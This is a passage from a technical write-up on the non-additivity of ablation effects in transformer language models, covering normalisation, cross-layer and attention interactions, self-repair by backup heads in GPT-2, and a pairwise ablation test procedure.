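All the neurons in an MLP block receive the same normalised vector as input. Ablating neuron i removes aᵢwᵢ from the block's output but doesn't change the activation of any other neuron j in the block, because earlier layers have already produced the block's input. This holds at every token position within a single forward pass. If the model is generating text, the ablation may change the next token, and then the inputs to later passes will differ.

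Liu and colleagues conclude from this that Δ({i,j}) = Δ(i) + Δ(j) is "exact" for any two neurons in one layer. Their argument does prove that the changes to the residual stream add up, since ablating both neurons removes aᵢwᵢ + aⱼwⱼ, the sum of what the two single ablations remove. But the effects on F add up only if the rest of the model preserves this additivity. Later attention and MLP blocks are nonlinear, as is the normalisation after the last layer.

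Even two neurons in the last layer have a nonlinear step, the final normalisation, between them and F. This is easy to miss because Liu and colleagues write F as a fixed direction multiplied by the model's final hidden state, plus a constant, which looks linear. That formula is correct for the vector after normalisation, but the outputs of all the neurons sum to the vector before it. Liu and colleagues' same-layer measurements on Llama-3.1-8B gave an average ε of 0.064. This is small, but if the contributions added exactly, ε would be zero apart from measurement error.

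### What the final normalisation does

RMS normalisation, the usual kind in recent models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates:

N(x) = x / √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

Models also multiply each coordinate by a learned constant and add a tiny number under the square root. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, subtracts the mean first. In both versions, each output coordinate depends on every input coordinate through the denominator.

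In a simple example, the residual stream has two coordinates and its final vector is (3, 4). F is the first coordinate after normalisation. In the last layer, neuron A adds (1, 0) to the stream and neuron B adds (0, 2).

| Ablated | Final vector | Denominator | F | Effect Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (3, 4) | 3.536 | 0.849 | – |
| A | (2, 4) | 3.162 | 0.632 | 0.216 |
| B | (3, 2) | 2.550 | 1.177 | −0.328 |
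| A and B | (2, 2) | 2.000 | 1.000 | −0.151 |

The single effects sum to −0.112 and the joint effect is −0.151, so the interaction is −0.039 and ε is about 0.26.

B writes nothing in the direction that F reads. It affects F only by making the vector longer, so ablating it shrinks the denominator and raises F. With the denominator fixed at 3.536, A's effect would be 0.283 and B's would be zero, and the two effects would add up exactly. But the predicted joint effect of 0.283 would have the wrong sign.

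ε is large in this example for two reasons. First, the single effects have opposite signs, so the joint effect that ε divides by is small. The interaction is only 7% of the sum of the single effects' absolute values, 0.544. Second, each neuron supplies a large part of the final vector. If the vector were (30, 40) and the neurons wrote the same amounts as before, the single effects would be 0.0184 and −0.0278, the joint effect would be −0.0094, and the interaction would be about −0.00009, which lowers ε to 0.009. The single effects would be 12 times smaller, and the interaction more than 400 times smaller. Most neurons in a real model write little compared with the whole residual stream, so the final normalisation alone should cause only small interactions between most pairs.

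The change in LayerNorm's denominator still matters for larger components, such as attention heads. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) subtracted each head's output from the final vector of GPT-2 small and renormalised. The usual shortcut, which keeps the old denominator, differed from this result by 49% of the average true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). They also fine-tuned a version of the model to divide by a fixed number. Its error was zero because removing a head can't change that number.

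The same paper describes real neurons that resemble B. Three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP block of GPT-2 medium have large output weights but push all logits by nearly the same amount, so they act mainly through the denominator. Mean-ablating any one of them raised the model's prediction error, but this effect disappeared in the version without normalisation.

A shrinking denominator can also hide part of an ablation's damage, because it enlarges what is left. In the table, this offsets 24% of A's direct contribution, reducing it from 0.283 to 0.216. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that the change in denominator offsets around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average, after clipping each measurement to between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were often extreme.

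Removing normalisation from a transformer leaves other nonlinearities in place. Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping in an activation from another prompt and would be exact in a linear model. On 480 prompts, removing normalisation from GPT-2 small did not make attribution patching more accurate. Gong and colleagues repeated their ablations on the same model with every normalisation denominator fixed at its original value. The score of their method for spotting backup heads, which take over when other heads are missing, rose from 0.941 to 0.983 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), so rescaling did not make these heads respond.

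### Neurons in different layers

If j is in a later layer than i, ablating i can also change j's activation. Write r for the residual stream that reaches j's layer, and Z for the denominator that normalises it. The input to j's gate is (g · r)/Z, where g is its gate vector. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, split this input into one term for each earlier component. Neuron i's term is

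aᵢ (g · wᵢ) / Z

The dot product g · wᵢ is fixed by the weights and measures how strongly j's gate responds to the direction i writes in. Ablating i removes i's term from the gate's input and changes Z. The blocks between i and j also receive a different input, so their terms may change too. j's other input, u · r/Z, changes in the same way. Neuron j then has a new activation, aⱼ*, so ablating j as well removes aⱼ*wⱼ from the residual stream instead of aⱼwⱼ.

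To see the interaction on its own, suppose everything after j is linear, so that j contributes cⱼ times its activation to F. Its effect is cⱼaⱼ in the intact model and cⱼaⱼ* once i is ablated, which gives

I(i,j) = cⱼ(aⱼ* − aⱼ)

For example, let j's gate input be 2.0, its other input 1.5 and cⱼ = 0.5. Its activation is Swish(2.0) × 1.5 = 2.64, so its single effect is 1.32. Suppose i supplies 0.8 of the gate input and 0.3 of the other, and adds 0.3 directly to F. Ablating i alone lowers j's activation to Swish(1.2) × 1.2 = 1.11, which lowers F by 0.77. With the direct 0.3, i's single effect is 1.07. Ablating both lowers F by 0.3 + 1.32 = 1.62, so the interaction is 1.62 − 1.07 − 1.32 = −0.77.

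Changing j can't affect i's activation, because i comes first. But the interaction is symmetric, so ablating j lowers i's effect by 0.77, just as ablating i lowers j's effect by 0.77. That part of i's effect passes through j, so ablating j leaves only i's direct effect of 0.3.

Liu and colleagues estimate that ε across layers is roughly one neuron's effect divided by F in the intact model, and conclude that ε is negligible when each neuron has a small share. This is a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude, but it isn't an upper bound. A neuron's total effect can be small because later neurons respond to it in opposite ways. For instance, ablating it can weaken one later neuron and strengthen another. Each response is an interaction and can be much larger than the total effect.

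The weights give better grounds for expecting small interactions. Knittel and Pfister found that most dot products between a neuron's input weights and the output vectors of earlier components are close to zero. In four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B, they kept only the most relevant 5% of the earlier neurons and attention dimensions and replaced the rest with their averages. In most layers, the altered inputs still separated active from inactive neurons with a score above 0.9 on a scale from 0.5 to 1. The layers just before a neuron's own contained a disproportionate share of the relevant components.

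So two neurons picked at random from different layers probably have little direct connection. However, 5% of the components before the last MLP block of GPT-2 small is still about 2,100 components. Knittel and Pfister also held the denominator fixed in this test, which excludes any interaction through it. Neurons that rank highly for the same behaviour aren't a random pick, and may well be more closely connected than most pairs.

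MLP neurons in the same layer don't feed into each other, but an attention head can affect the MLP neurons in its own layer. This is because in most transformers, a layer's attention heads write to the residual stream before its MLP block reads it. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives a formula for how ablating a head changes the MLP block's output. To first order, the change is the head's missing contribution multiplied by the block's local slope. The remaining error is at most a constant times the square of that contribution's size.

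Khemais also ran 39 ablations on small transformers trained on an artificial task. The larger the interaction, the worse an additive model predicted the ablated network, with a rank correlation of −0.83. In the first 14 ablations, a threshold on the interaction seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones, but it failed on the other 25.

### The route through attention

An MLP neuron writes only at its own token position, so it can affect a neuron at another position only through attention. Each later attention head computes a query at the position it writes to, and a key and a value at every position it can attend to. The match between the query and each key determines how much attention that position gets, and the head outputs the average of the values, weighted by attention. The forum post *formalizing composition* distinguishes the routes between components through the query, key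 and value as Q-, K- and V-composition.

If the attention weights stay the same, the attention output changes in proportion to any change in a value. A change in a query or key has a nonlinear effect on the weights, which always sum to 1, so more attention to one position leaves less for the others. Suppose one neuron supplies part of a key and another supplies part of the value at the same position. The first neuron affects how much of the second's contribution gets through, so the two interact even if they are in the same layer.

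Neurons' effects through later attention heads can matter more than their direct effects. In CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the direct contributions of MLP layers barely vary between images, so *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) studies the effects through attention instead. ("Second-order" here refers to this two-step path, not to interactions between pairs.) Liu and colleagues, citing companion work, also attribute the larger cross-layer violations they found on Llama-3.1-8B to attention, but their evidence against direct coupling between MLP layers comes from a different model, Llama-3.2-3B.

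Some methods avoid the problem by replacing or freezing the nonlinear parts of the model. In their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers describe a method that replaces the MLP layers with transcoders, which are learned substitutes made of mostly inactive features, and freezes the attention weights and normalisation denominators. For a given prompt, the direct influences between features are then linear and add up. Ablating the real model without freezing these parts can give a different result from the linear prediction, as in the table above.

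### Interaction as curvature

All of these mechanisms fit one formula. Let H(s,t) be the value of F when neuron i has lost a share s of its activation and neuron j a share t, so that H(0,0) is the intact model and H(1,1) has both ablated. By the definition of the interaction,

I(i,j) = −[H(1,1) − H(0,1) − H(1,0) + H(0,0)]

For any fixed t, H(1,t) − H(0,t) is the integral of ∂H/∂s as s goes from 0 to 1. The bracket is this difference at t = 1 minus the same difference at t = 0. Writing that change as an integral over t gives

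I(i,j) = −∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂²H/∂s∂t ds dt

The mixed second derivative measures how F's sensitivity to one neuron changes as the other is turned down.

For two neurons in the same layer, let δᵢ = aᵢwᵢ and δⱼ = aⱼwⱼ be the vectors that the ablations remove, and let Ψ be the rest of the model, from the residual stream after that layer to F. Then H(s,t) = Ψ(r − sδᵢ − tδⱼ), where r is now the intact stream at that point. By the chain rule, the mixed derivative is δᵢᵀ∇²Ψδⱼ, where ∇²Ψ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Averaging the Hessian over the parallelogram that s and t sweep out gives

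I(i,j) = −δᵢᵀ H̄ δⱼ

|I(i,j)| ≤ ‖δᵢ‖ × ‖δⱼ‖ × the largest value of ‖∇²Ψ‖ on the parallelogram

The norm of the Hessian is the strongest curvature in any direction. In the example with the vector (3, 4), the two removed vectors have lengths 1 and 2, and the strongest curvature is 0.202, at (2, 2). The bound is therefore 1 × 2 × 0.202 ≈ 0.40, about ten times the actual interaction of 0.039. It is loose because it assumes that both changes point in the direction of strongest curvature, at the point where that curvature is greatest.

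Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this result (Proposition 3.2) for a single component and everything that bypasses it in the residual stream. The proof works for any two fixed vectors added to the same stream, so it also covers two neurons in one layer. It requires Ψ to have continuous second derivatives, and they show that softmax attention, GELU, Swish, LayerNorm and RMS normalisation all meet this condition.

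For neurons in different layers, j's activation depends on s, and the mixed derivative gains a term. If Ψ now starts after j's layer and v is the rate at which the residual stream there changes with s, then

∂²H/∂s∂t = −(daⱼ/ds)(∇Ψ · wⱼ) − aⱼ wⱼᵀ∇²Ψ v

The second term is curvature again. The first is the change in j's activation multiplied by F's sensitivity to that activation. It can be large even if everything after j is linear, and it doesn't shrink when aⱼ is small. A later neuron may be almost inactive in the intact model and have almost no effect when ablated alone, but still interact strongly with i if ablating i activates it. The sizes of δᵢ and δⱼ in the intact model therefore don't bound interactions between layers.

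The same-layer bound explains why the type of ablation matters so much. In Yavuz's capital-city experiment, the 12 neurons' activations were about 21 times larger than their typical variation between questions, so resampling typically changes each neuron about 21 times less than zero ablation does. For two of these neurons in the same layer, the product of the changes is about 440 times smaller, and the bound falls by a similar factor if the curvature is about the same.

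Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw this dependence on size in attention heads. They moved the activations of six GPT-2 small heads gradually towards their values on another prompt, and each head's interaction with the rest of the model grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. They also ranked heads in two ways, by putting activations from an altered prompt into the original run and by putting activations from the original prompt into the altered run. The two rankings would be the same if there were no interactions. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between the rankings was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the name-completion task with all names replaced, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

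### Bounds from the weights

Using the bound requires a number for the curvature. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) tries to calculate one from a model's weights. He derives the same double integral for ablations in two different layers, then examines how much a change in the earlier layer can grow before it reaches the later one. This depends on how strongly each block in between responds to its input. A bound for attention was missing because its response has no upper limit that holds for all inputs, so Khemais bounds it at the activations of a particular run.

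Let o be a head's output at one position and y the normalised input at an earlier position. Let α be the attention that the head pays to that earlier position, v the value vector there, q the query and d the head's dimension. The exact response is

∂o/∂y = αW_V + α(v − o)(W_Kᵀq)ᵀ/√d

where W_V and W_K are the matrices that produce values and keys. The first term is the change in the content that the head copies, and the second is the shift in attention. Both are proportional to α, so a position that receives little attention passes little on. It follows that the size of the response is at most

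α‖W_V‖ + α‖v − o‖ × ‖W_K‖ × ‖q‖/√d

A looser version replaces v, o and q with limits calculated from the weights. Both versions cover only changes at one earlier position, so they leave out the query route.

Khemais checked the two bounds on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using six heads between layers 1 and 28 and two earlier positions for each. At each of these 12 sites, Khemais made 24 small random changes to the input and measured the head's response. Both bounds held at every site. The tighter bound exceeded the measured response by a factor of 12 to 111, with a median of 71, and the weights-only bound exceeded it by a median factor of 170,000. Random changes may miss the direction in which the head responds most, so the bounds could be somewhat tighter than these figures suggest. The test is good at catching errors in the algebra, but the weights-only bound is much too loose to be used for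 prediction.

Bounding an interaction between distant layers would require multiplying such bounds across every block in between, and Khemais leaves open whether the result would still be useful. If each of three attention blocks contributed an excess factor of 71, the product would be about 360,000 times too large, and the MLP blocks would add their own excess factors. Khemais also derives a curvature bound for a normalisation step followed by an MLP block, which was 650 to 2,400 times larger than the largest curvature found in five small networks.

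Measuring interactions directly is more informative for now. Khemais tested three pairs of components in the same Qwen model, each on a different name-completion prompt. Each pair consisted of one attention head and one whole MLP block from different layers. The interactions were 7%, 12% and 33% of the summed sizes of the two components' separate effects. Khemais looked for a rule that would predict the signs of the interactions and found none.

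### When interactions vanish

The formula also shows that there is no interaction if one of the ablations changes nothing, or if the rest of the model is additively separable over the range that the ablations cover, so that F is a function of s plus a function of t. Separable models include affine functions, which are linear apart from a constant, and strongly nonlinear models in which the two neurons feed separate calculations whose results are added at the end. The range matters because a model can be close to affine for small changes and far from it for large ones.

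Compiled transformers come closest to full separability. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable programs into transformer weights, so that researchers can test interpretability methods on models they fully understand. The compiler stores each program variable in its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Two components can interact only if some operation combines what they write, for example by comparing two counts.

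Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each component and its bypass in all 129 Tracr programs from InterpBench, a benchmark for methods that search for circuits. In 99 of them, every interaction was below 0.00001. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. A method that adds up the effects of single components could therefore do well on most of these programs and still fail on a trained language model, where nothing keeps different variables in separate directions.

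## Components whose contribution changes when another is removed

The clearest failures of additivity come from self-repair, in which a behaviour partly survives an ablation because other components change their contributions. Most of the evidence concerns attention heads in GPT-2 small, so it applies to MLP neurons only by analogy. Unlike a neuron, a head moves information between token positions and can write in many directions. GPT-2 small also has only 144 heads, each writing far more than a typical neuron, and the curvature bound in the previous section allows larger changes to interact more. One recent study measured single neurons and also found interactions.

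### The indirect-object task

The name-completion task in earlier sections is called indirect-object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". F is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues assigned 26 heads to the circuit for this task. Heads in the early layers detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass this on to the last position, where three name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two negative name movers lower it. The remaining eight are backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues found by ablating the three name movers together and looking for other heads that now had a large direct effect on F.

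Gong and colleagues measured how far these groups are from additive, using zero ablation. In the intact model, F was 2.57 on average.

| Ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads lowers F by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects. The effects of a random set of the same size were approximately additive. Effects are also nearly additive within each of the two groups, so a researcher who tested only the name movers would miss the interaction between the groups. Ablating the name movers alone lowers F by 0.28 and ablating the backups alone lowers it by 0.30, so the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Once the name movers are gone, ablating the backups lowers F by 1.02.

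The three name movers contribute 2.52 directly to F, but removing all of them lowers F by only 11%, so they look unimportant in an ablation test. After the removal, the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and the combined contribution of the other 133 heads rises from −0.77 to +0.39. The heads on the backup list therefore supply only about half of the compensation, and the other 133 heads supply the rest.

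Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response matters by ablating the name movers while holding the eight backups at their original outputs. F fell by a further 0.57.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' method for finding such heads, conditional co-ablation, needs a primary set, which the researcher chooses in advance. Here it is the three name movers, and the candidates are the other 141 heads. The procedure is:

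1. Run the intact model and record the logits and the probability p of every token in the vocabulary.
2. Ablate one candidate alone and record the change in each logit.
3. Reduce these changes to one number, their variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Average this over prompts.
4. Ablate the primary set and record the new logits.
5. Ablate the candidate as well, and measure the further change in the same way, with the same weights.
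6. Subtract the number in step 3 from the number in step 5.

If v is the list of logit changes and v̄ their weighted average, the number in steps 3 and 5 is

E(v) = sum over tokens k of pₖ (vₖ − v̄)²

averaged over prompts. It ignores any shift that affects all logits equally, and it requires no decision about which answer is right. The candidate's score is E after removal minus E before. A head that is equally important in both conditions scores zero, and a head that becomes important only after the primary set is gone scores high.

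Gong and colleagues then checked how well the ranking separates the eight documented backups from the other candidates. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so chance level is 0.5. They also tried two gradient methods, attribution patching and a variant of it called GradDrop, which handles effects that cancel better.

| Score based on | Intact model | Primary set ablated | Difference |
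|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Most of the gain comes from comparing the two conditions, since gradients do nearly as well as ablation once the researcher takes the difference. The choice of primary set also matters. Sixteen other trios of heads were picked from 5,000 because ablating them disturbed the output about as much as ablating the primary set. Using these trios instead gave a score of 0.40 for recovering the backups, which is worse than chance.

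Scoring the 141 candidates takes 283 evaluations besides the intact run. Measuring each candidate's interaction with each of the three name movers separately and summing the results takes 567 evaluations and reaches 0.927. In this circuit, pair interactions therefore contain nearly all the information needed to find the backups, if one already knows which pairs to test.

Conditional co-ablation ranks only four of the eight documented backup heads in its top eight. The backup labels also come from a similar experiment, since Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of five heads from the intact model alone, based on what each head attends to, what it copies and how much it writes. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 at recovering these heads, against 0.444 for single ablation, so the similarity between the method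 and the labeling experiment doesn't explain the method's success.

Evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. Across twelve tests in GPT-2 small with four kinds of primary set, the rank correlation between a head's score and how much repair it carried averaged only 0.12, though it was positive in eleven. On eight other models, ablating the primary set together with the heads the method chose always did more damage than ablating it with random heads. But the heads chosen by GradDrop, which uses only the intact model, did slightly more damage on average than the method's when ablated the same way.

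### Why the intact model may not reveal a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component. Their construction uses a primary set, a backup and a component that does nothing. Let q be 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is ablated. Let b and n be the activations of the backup and the irrelevant component, both equal to 1 in the intact model and 0 under ablation. Written for a single output score, the model is

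F = c + q + (1 − q)b

where c is a constant. In the intact model, q = 1 and the last term vanishes, so F = c + 1 whatever b is. Three facts follow. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and neither does ablating the irrelevant component. The gradient of F with respect to b is 1 − q = 0, and the gradient with respect to n is also 0. The two activations are equal. A score calculated from a component's own activation, gradient and single effect must therefore be the same for both.

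When the primary set is ablated, F becomes c + b, which is still c + 1, so the backup compensates fully. Ablating the backup as well lowers F by 1, while ablating the irrelevant component still has no effect. Conditional co-ablation therefore gives the backup a positive score and the irrelevant component a score of zero.

The proof assumes that each component is scored from its own readings, so it doesn't cover measurements of the intact model that compare components with each other. Such comparisons can help find backups. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers, and recovered the backups with a score of 0.93 without ablating anything. The match was weaker when they compared the effect of ablating the heads this ranking picked out with the effect of ablating the documented backups.

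The proof also doesn't cover methods that evaluate the model away from its intact state. If integrated gradients moves q and b together from 0 to 1, the backup gets 0.5, like the substitutes in the earlier example, and the irrelevant component gets 0. The Shapley values are the same. Gong and colleagues tested a form of integrated gradients that reached only 0.581, but it scaled one attention layer at a time. The two name movers in layer 9 were fully active while it scored the heads in layers 10 and 11, which may be why it missed the backups.

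### Interactions between MLP layers, and between heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a smaller failure of additivity in MLP layers. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. F is the average logit of the endings above 32 minus the average logit of the others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues mean-ablated whole MLP layers, using averages over prompts whose first year ends in 01.

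Ablating layer 1 (counting from 0) lowered F by 0.374, and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. These effects sum to 0.891, but ablating both layers lowered F by 1.107, so the interaction is +0.216 and ε is about 0.20. Layers 2 and 3 also had a positive interaction, of +0.134. The other four pairs among the first four layers had negative interactions, from −0.039 to −0.391, as expected if the later layer uses the earlier layer's output. Earlier work had described these layers as roughly a chain, but a chain can't explain the two positive interactions.

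Mean-ablating an MLP layer is the same as mean-ablating every neuron in it, so by the Möbius expansion, the interaction between two layers is the sum of all the interaction terms that involve neurons from both. Since layers 1 and 2 interact, at least some of their neurons must interact too. But each layer has 3,072 neurons, which makes about 9.4 million pairs between the two. If the 0.216 were spread evenly over those pairs, each would interact by about 0.00000002, far too little to detect. A test of a few random pairs could therefore find nothing even though the layers clearly interact.

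Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured interactions between heads in the indirect-object task, using resample ablation from prompts with different names. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that supplies its information interacted negatively, and the strongest interaction was −0.503.

In the same paper, ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered F by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone did. The heads outside the circuit help the right answer when the circuit is intact and hurt it when the circuit is ablated, so no single score could describe their contribution in both conditions.

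However, two heads with the same function aren't necessarily substitutes. According to Wang and colleagues, four of the eight backups behave like name movers, but ablating the three name movers changed the effect of three of these four by at most 0.02. The heads that gained most were backups that Wang and colleagues had described as behaving differently. This may partly explain why conditional co-ablation put only half of the documented backups in its top eight, though the two studies used different types of ablation.

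### Single neurons and the dose axis

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, looked for such effects in single neurons. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. They paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact it asserted, so that one was true and the other false. F is the average logit of the right answer's tokens, such as "True" and "true", minus the average for the wrong answer's tokens.

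Each model had one or two unusually important neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core. Replacing the core's activation with its activation on the partner statement cut F, summed over the two statements, by 53 to 57%. This swap reverses the core's signal, so removing the signal would presumably reduce F by about half as much.

Ahmad and colleagues then varied the core's activation gradually. Let a be its activation on the current statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint of the two. At dose λ, the core's activation is

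a(λ) = m + (λ/2)(a − a′)

At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's value. Any other replacement value v also corresponds to a dose:

λ(v) = 2(v − m)/(a − a′)

Suppose the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so m = 2. On the true statement, zero ablation is a dose of 2(0 − 2)/2 = −2, which overshoots the partner's value. On the false statement, it is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the neuron's normal signal. The dose from mean ablation averages close to zero, but it reached 5.1 in size for individual pairs of statements. The same ablation rule can therefore be a quite different intervention on different prompts, and averaging over the prompts mixes these interventions.

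At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the effect of 81 other directions that come after the core. Of these, 54 are single MLP neurons and nearly all the rest are directions that attention heads write. They selected the directions from the weights alone, because each one raises or lowers the logits of words like "true", "wrong" or "fake". To measure a direction's effect at a given dose, they replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had the mirror-image dose. They propose that this effect follows a straight line for doses between −1 and 1:

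E(λ) = own + γλ

Each direction has one slope, γ, and two intercepts, one for true statements and one for false ones. They call this the affine law. We would expect it if the network is nearly linear over this range, because the core would then change the direction's activation in proportion to the dose.

A nonzero slope means that the direction's effect depends on the core, so the two interact. Removing the core's signal takes λ from 1 to 0 and changes the direction's effect by −γ. Like I(i,j), this change measures how the direction's effect depends on the core, but the two are not exactly equal because the value that replaces the direction's activation also changes with the dose. A negative slope corresponds to a positive interaction. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

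One of the strongest counterweights is neuron 13033 in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On true statements, its effect on F was −2.86 in the intact model but only −0.50 with the core fully swapped. The fitted line, with an intercept of −1.78 and a slope of −1.16, gives −2.94 and −0.62 for these two doses.

Ahmad and colleagues count 68 of the 81 directions as following the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Among the single neurons, they count 49 of 54. However, their criterion was a slope reliably different from zero, which shows that a direction responds to the core but not that it responds linearly. Most of the responses are also small. The median slope among the 49 neurons was 0.029 in size, while F averaged between 3.9 and 9.4 per statement, depending on the model. Detecting slopes this small took about 500 to 600 pairs of statements per model.

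In a separate test of the straight line, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the effects at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the effects at ½ and −½. The lines explained 91% of the variance at the new doses in Llama, 90% in Qwen, 80% in Gemma and 65% in Mistral. The median error was at most 9% of a direction's range. But the new doses lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve would do fairly well. Adding a quadratic term reduced the sum of squared errors at the new doses, relative to measurement noise, by a factor of about six. The response is therefore smooth and close to straight, with detectable curvature. It levels off once λ goes below −1.

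Ahmad and colleagues also found that the weights partly predict the strength of these interactions. For each direction, they calculated how well its input weights line up with the vector the core writes. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The alignment could help researchers choose which pairs to test, although it can't predict the sign of the interaction or account for influence that passes through attention patterns.

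Three of the models have two core neurons, so they could be tested for higher-order interactions. The three neurons have a third-order interaction if changing both cores together shifts a direction's effect by more or less than the sum of the shifts from changing each core separately. In Mistral, the joint shift was larger than the sum at the first two swap strengths tested. In Gemma, it was slightly smaller, averaging 0.43 for a full swap of both cores, while the separate swaps averaged 0.34 and 0.13, which sum to 0.47.

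These results don't show how common interactions are among neurons in general, because the cores are exceptionally important neurons and the 81 directions all write words related to the answer.

### Dormant backups or standing opposition

Gong and colleagues describe self-repair as recruitment, in which a backup is nearly inactive until the primary components are removed, and then takes over their function. Ahmad and colleagues think that some components constantly counteract the core's signal, in proportion to its strength, and that nothing switches on. When the signal weakens, these components counteract it less, which looks like repair.

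Both accounts predict a positive interaction. In an invented example, F is 2 in the intact model. On the first account, the primary component writes 2 and the backup writes nothing, but the backup writes 1 when the primary is removed. On the second, the primary writes 3 and an opponent writes −1, which drops to zero when the primary is removed.

| | Dormant backup | Standing opponent |
|---|---|---|
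| Single effect of the primary | 1 | 2 |
| Single effect of the other component | 0 | −1 |
| Sum of single effects | 1 | 1 |
| Joint effect | 2 | 2 |
| Interaction | +1 | +1 |

A pair test that reports only the joint effect, the sum of the single effects and the interaction gives identical results whether the other component is a dormant backup or an opponent. The two cases differ in that component's single effect, which is zero for a dormant backup and negative for an opponent.

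Ahmad and colleagues argue that the shape of the response also distinguishes a dormant backup from an opponent. They say a backup that switches on should stay at its resting level until the signal falls below some threshold, whereas an opponent should respond linearly. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter, the average effect of ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104, which looks like a straight line with no sign of a threshold. But a dormant backup can also respond linearly. In the equation from Gong and colleagues' proof, the backup's effect is 1 − q, which grows in a straight line as q falls from 1 to 0. The data are therefore evidence against a sudden switch, but they fit both accounts.

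Heads from the indirect-object circuit allow a better comparison because two of the studies measured the same ones. The middle columns come from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who ablated all three name movers. The slopes come from Ahmad and colleagues, who treated two of the name movers as the core and varied their dose. L10H7 means head 7 in layer 10.

| Head | Role | Effect in intact model | Effect after ablating name movers | Slope γ |
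|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.25 | +0.27 | −0.886 |
| L11H2 | backup | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.127 |
| L10H2 | backup | +0.05 | +0.31 | −0.084 |
| L10H6 | backup | +0.18 | +0.27 | −0.012 |
| L11H9 | backup | +0.05 | +0.11 | −0.018 |
| L10H10 | backup | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.018 |
| L10H1 | backup | +0.11 | +0.13 | −0.004 |

The slopes for L10H6 and L10H1 are not reliably different from zero. Apart from these two heads, the two studies agree well on which heads respond, despite their different methods. L10H7 stands out in both. Its interaction with the name movers is +1.52, more than those of all eight backups combined, and it clearly opposes the right answer in the intact model. Earlier work had found that this head suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress once the name movers are removed. L11H2 also opposes the right answer in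 the intact model.

L10H2 fits the other account. It has almost no effect in the intact model but a substantial one after the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues would still classify it as a counterweight, since their definition depends only on the slope. So although they find that all seven heads that follow the law in this circuit are counterweights, this doesn't mean that all seven oppose the right answer in the intact model. The circuit seems to contain both kinds of component, and the one with the largest response does oppose the right answer in the intact model.

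The distinction matters most when choosing which neurons to test in pairs. A ranking by single effects leaves out dormant backups and perfect substitutes. A strong opponent has a large negative effect, so a ranking by absolute size includes it, but a ranking that keeps only neurons that support the behaviour leaves it out.

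## The pairwise ablation test, step by step

The simplest way to test whether neuron contributions add up is to ablate neurons one at a time, then two at a time, and compare the results.

### The procedure

1. Fix the prompts, the output score F and the type of ablation.
2. Choose the neurons, usually the top few in some ranking.
3. Run the intact model and record F(∅).
4. Ablate each neuron alone and compute its single effect, Δ(i).
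5. Ablate each pair together and compute its joint effect, Δ({i,j}).
6. For each pair, compute the interaction I(i,j) and the relative violation, ε = |I(i,j)| / |Δ({i,j})|.
7. Compare I or ε with a threshold, or average it over the pairs.

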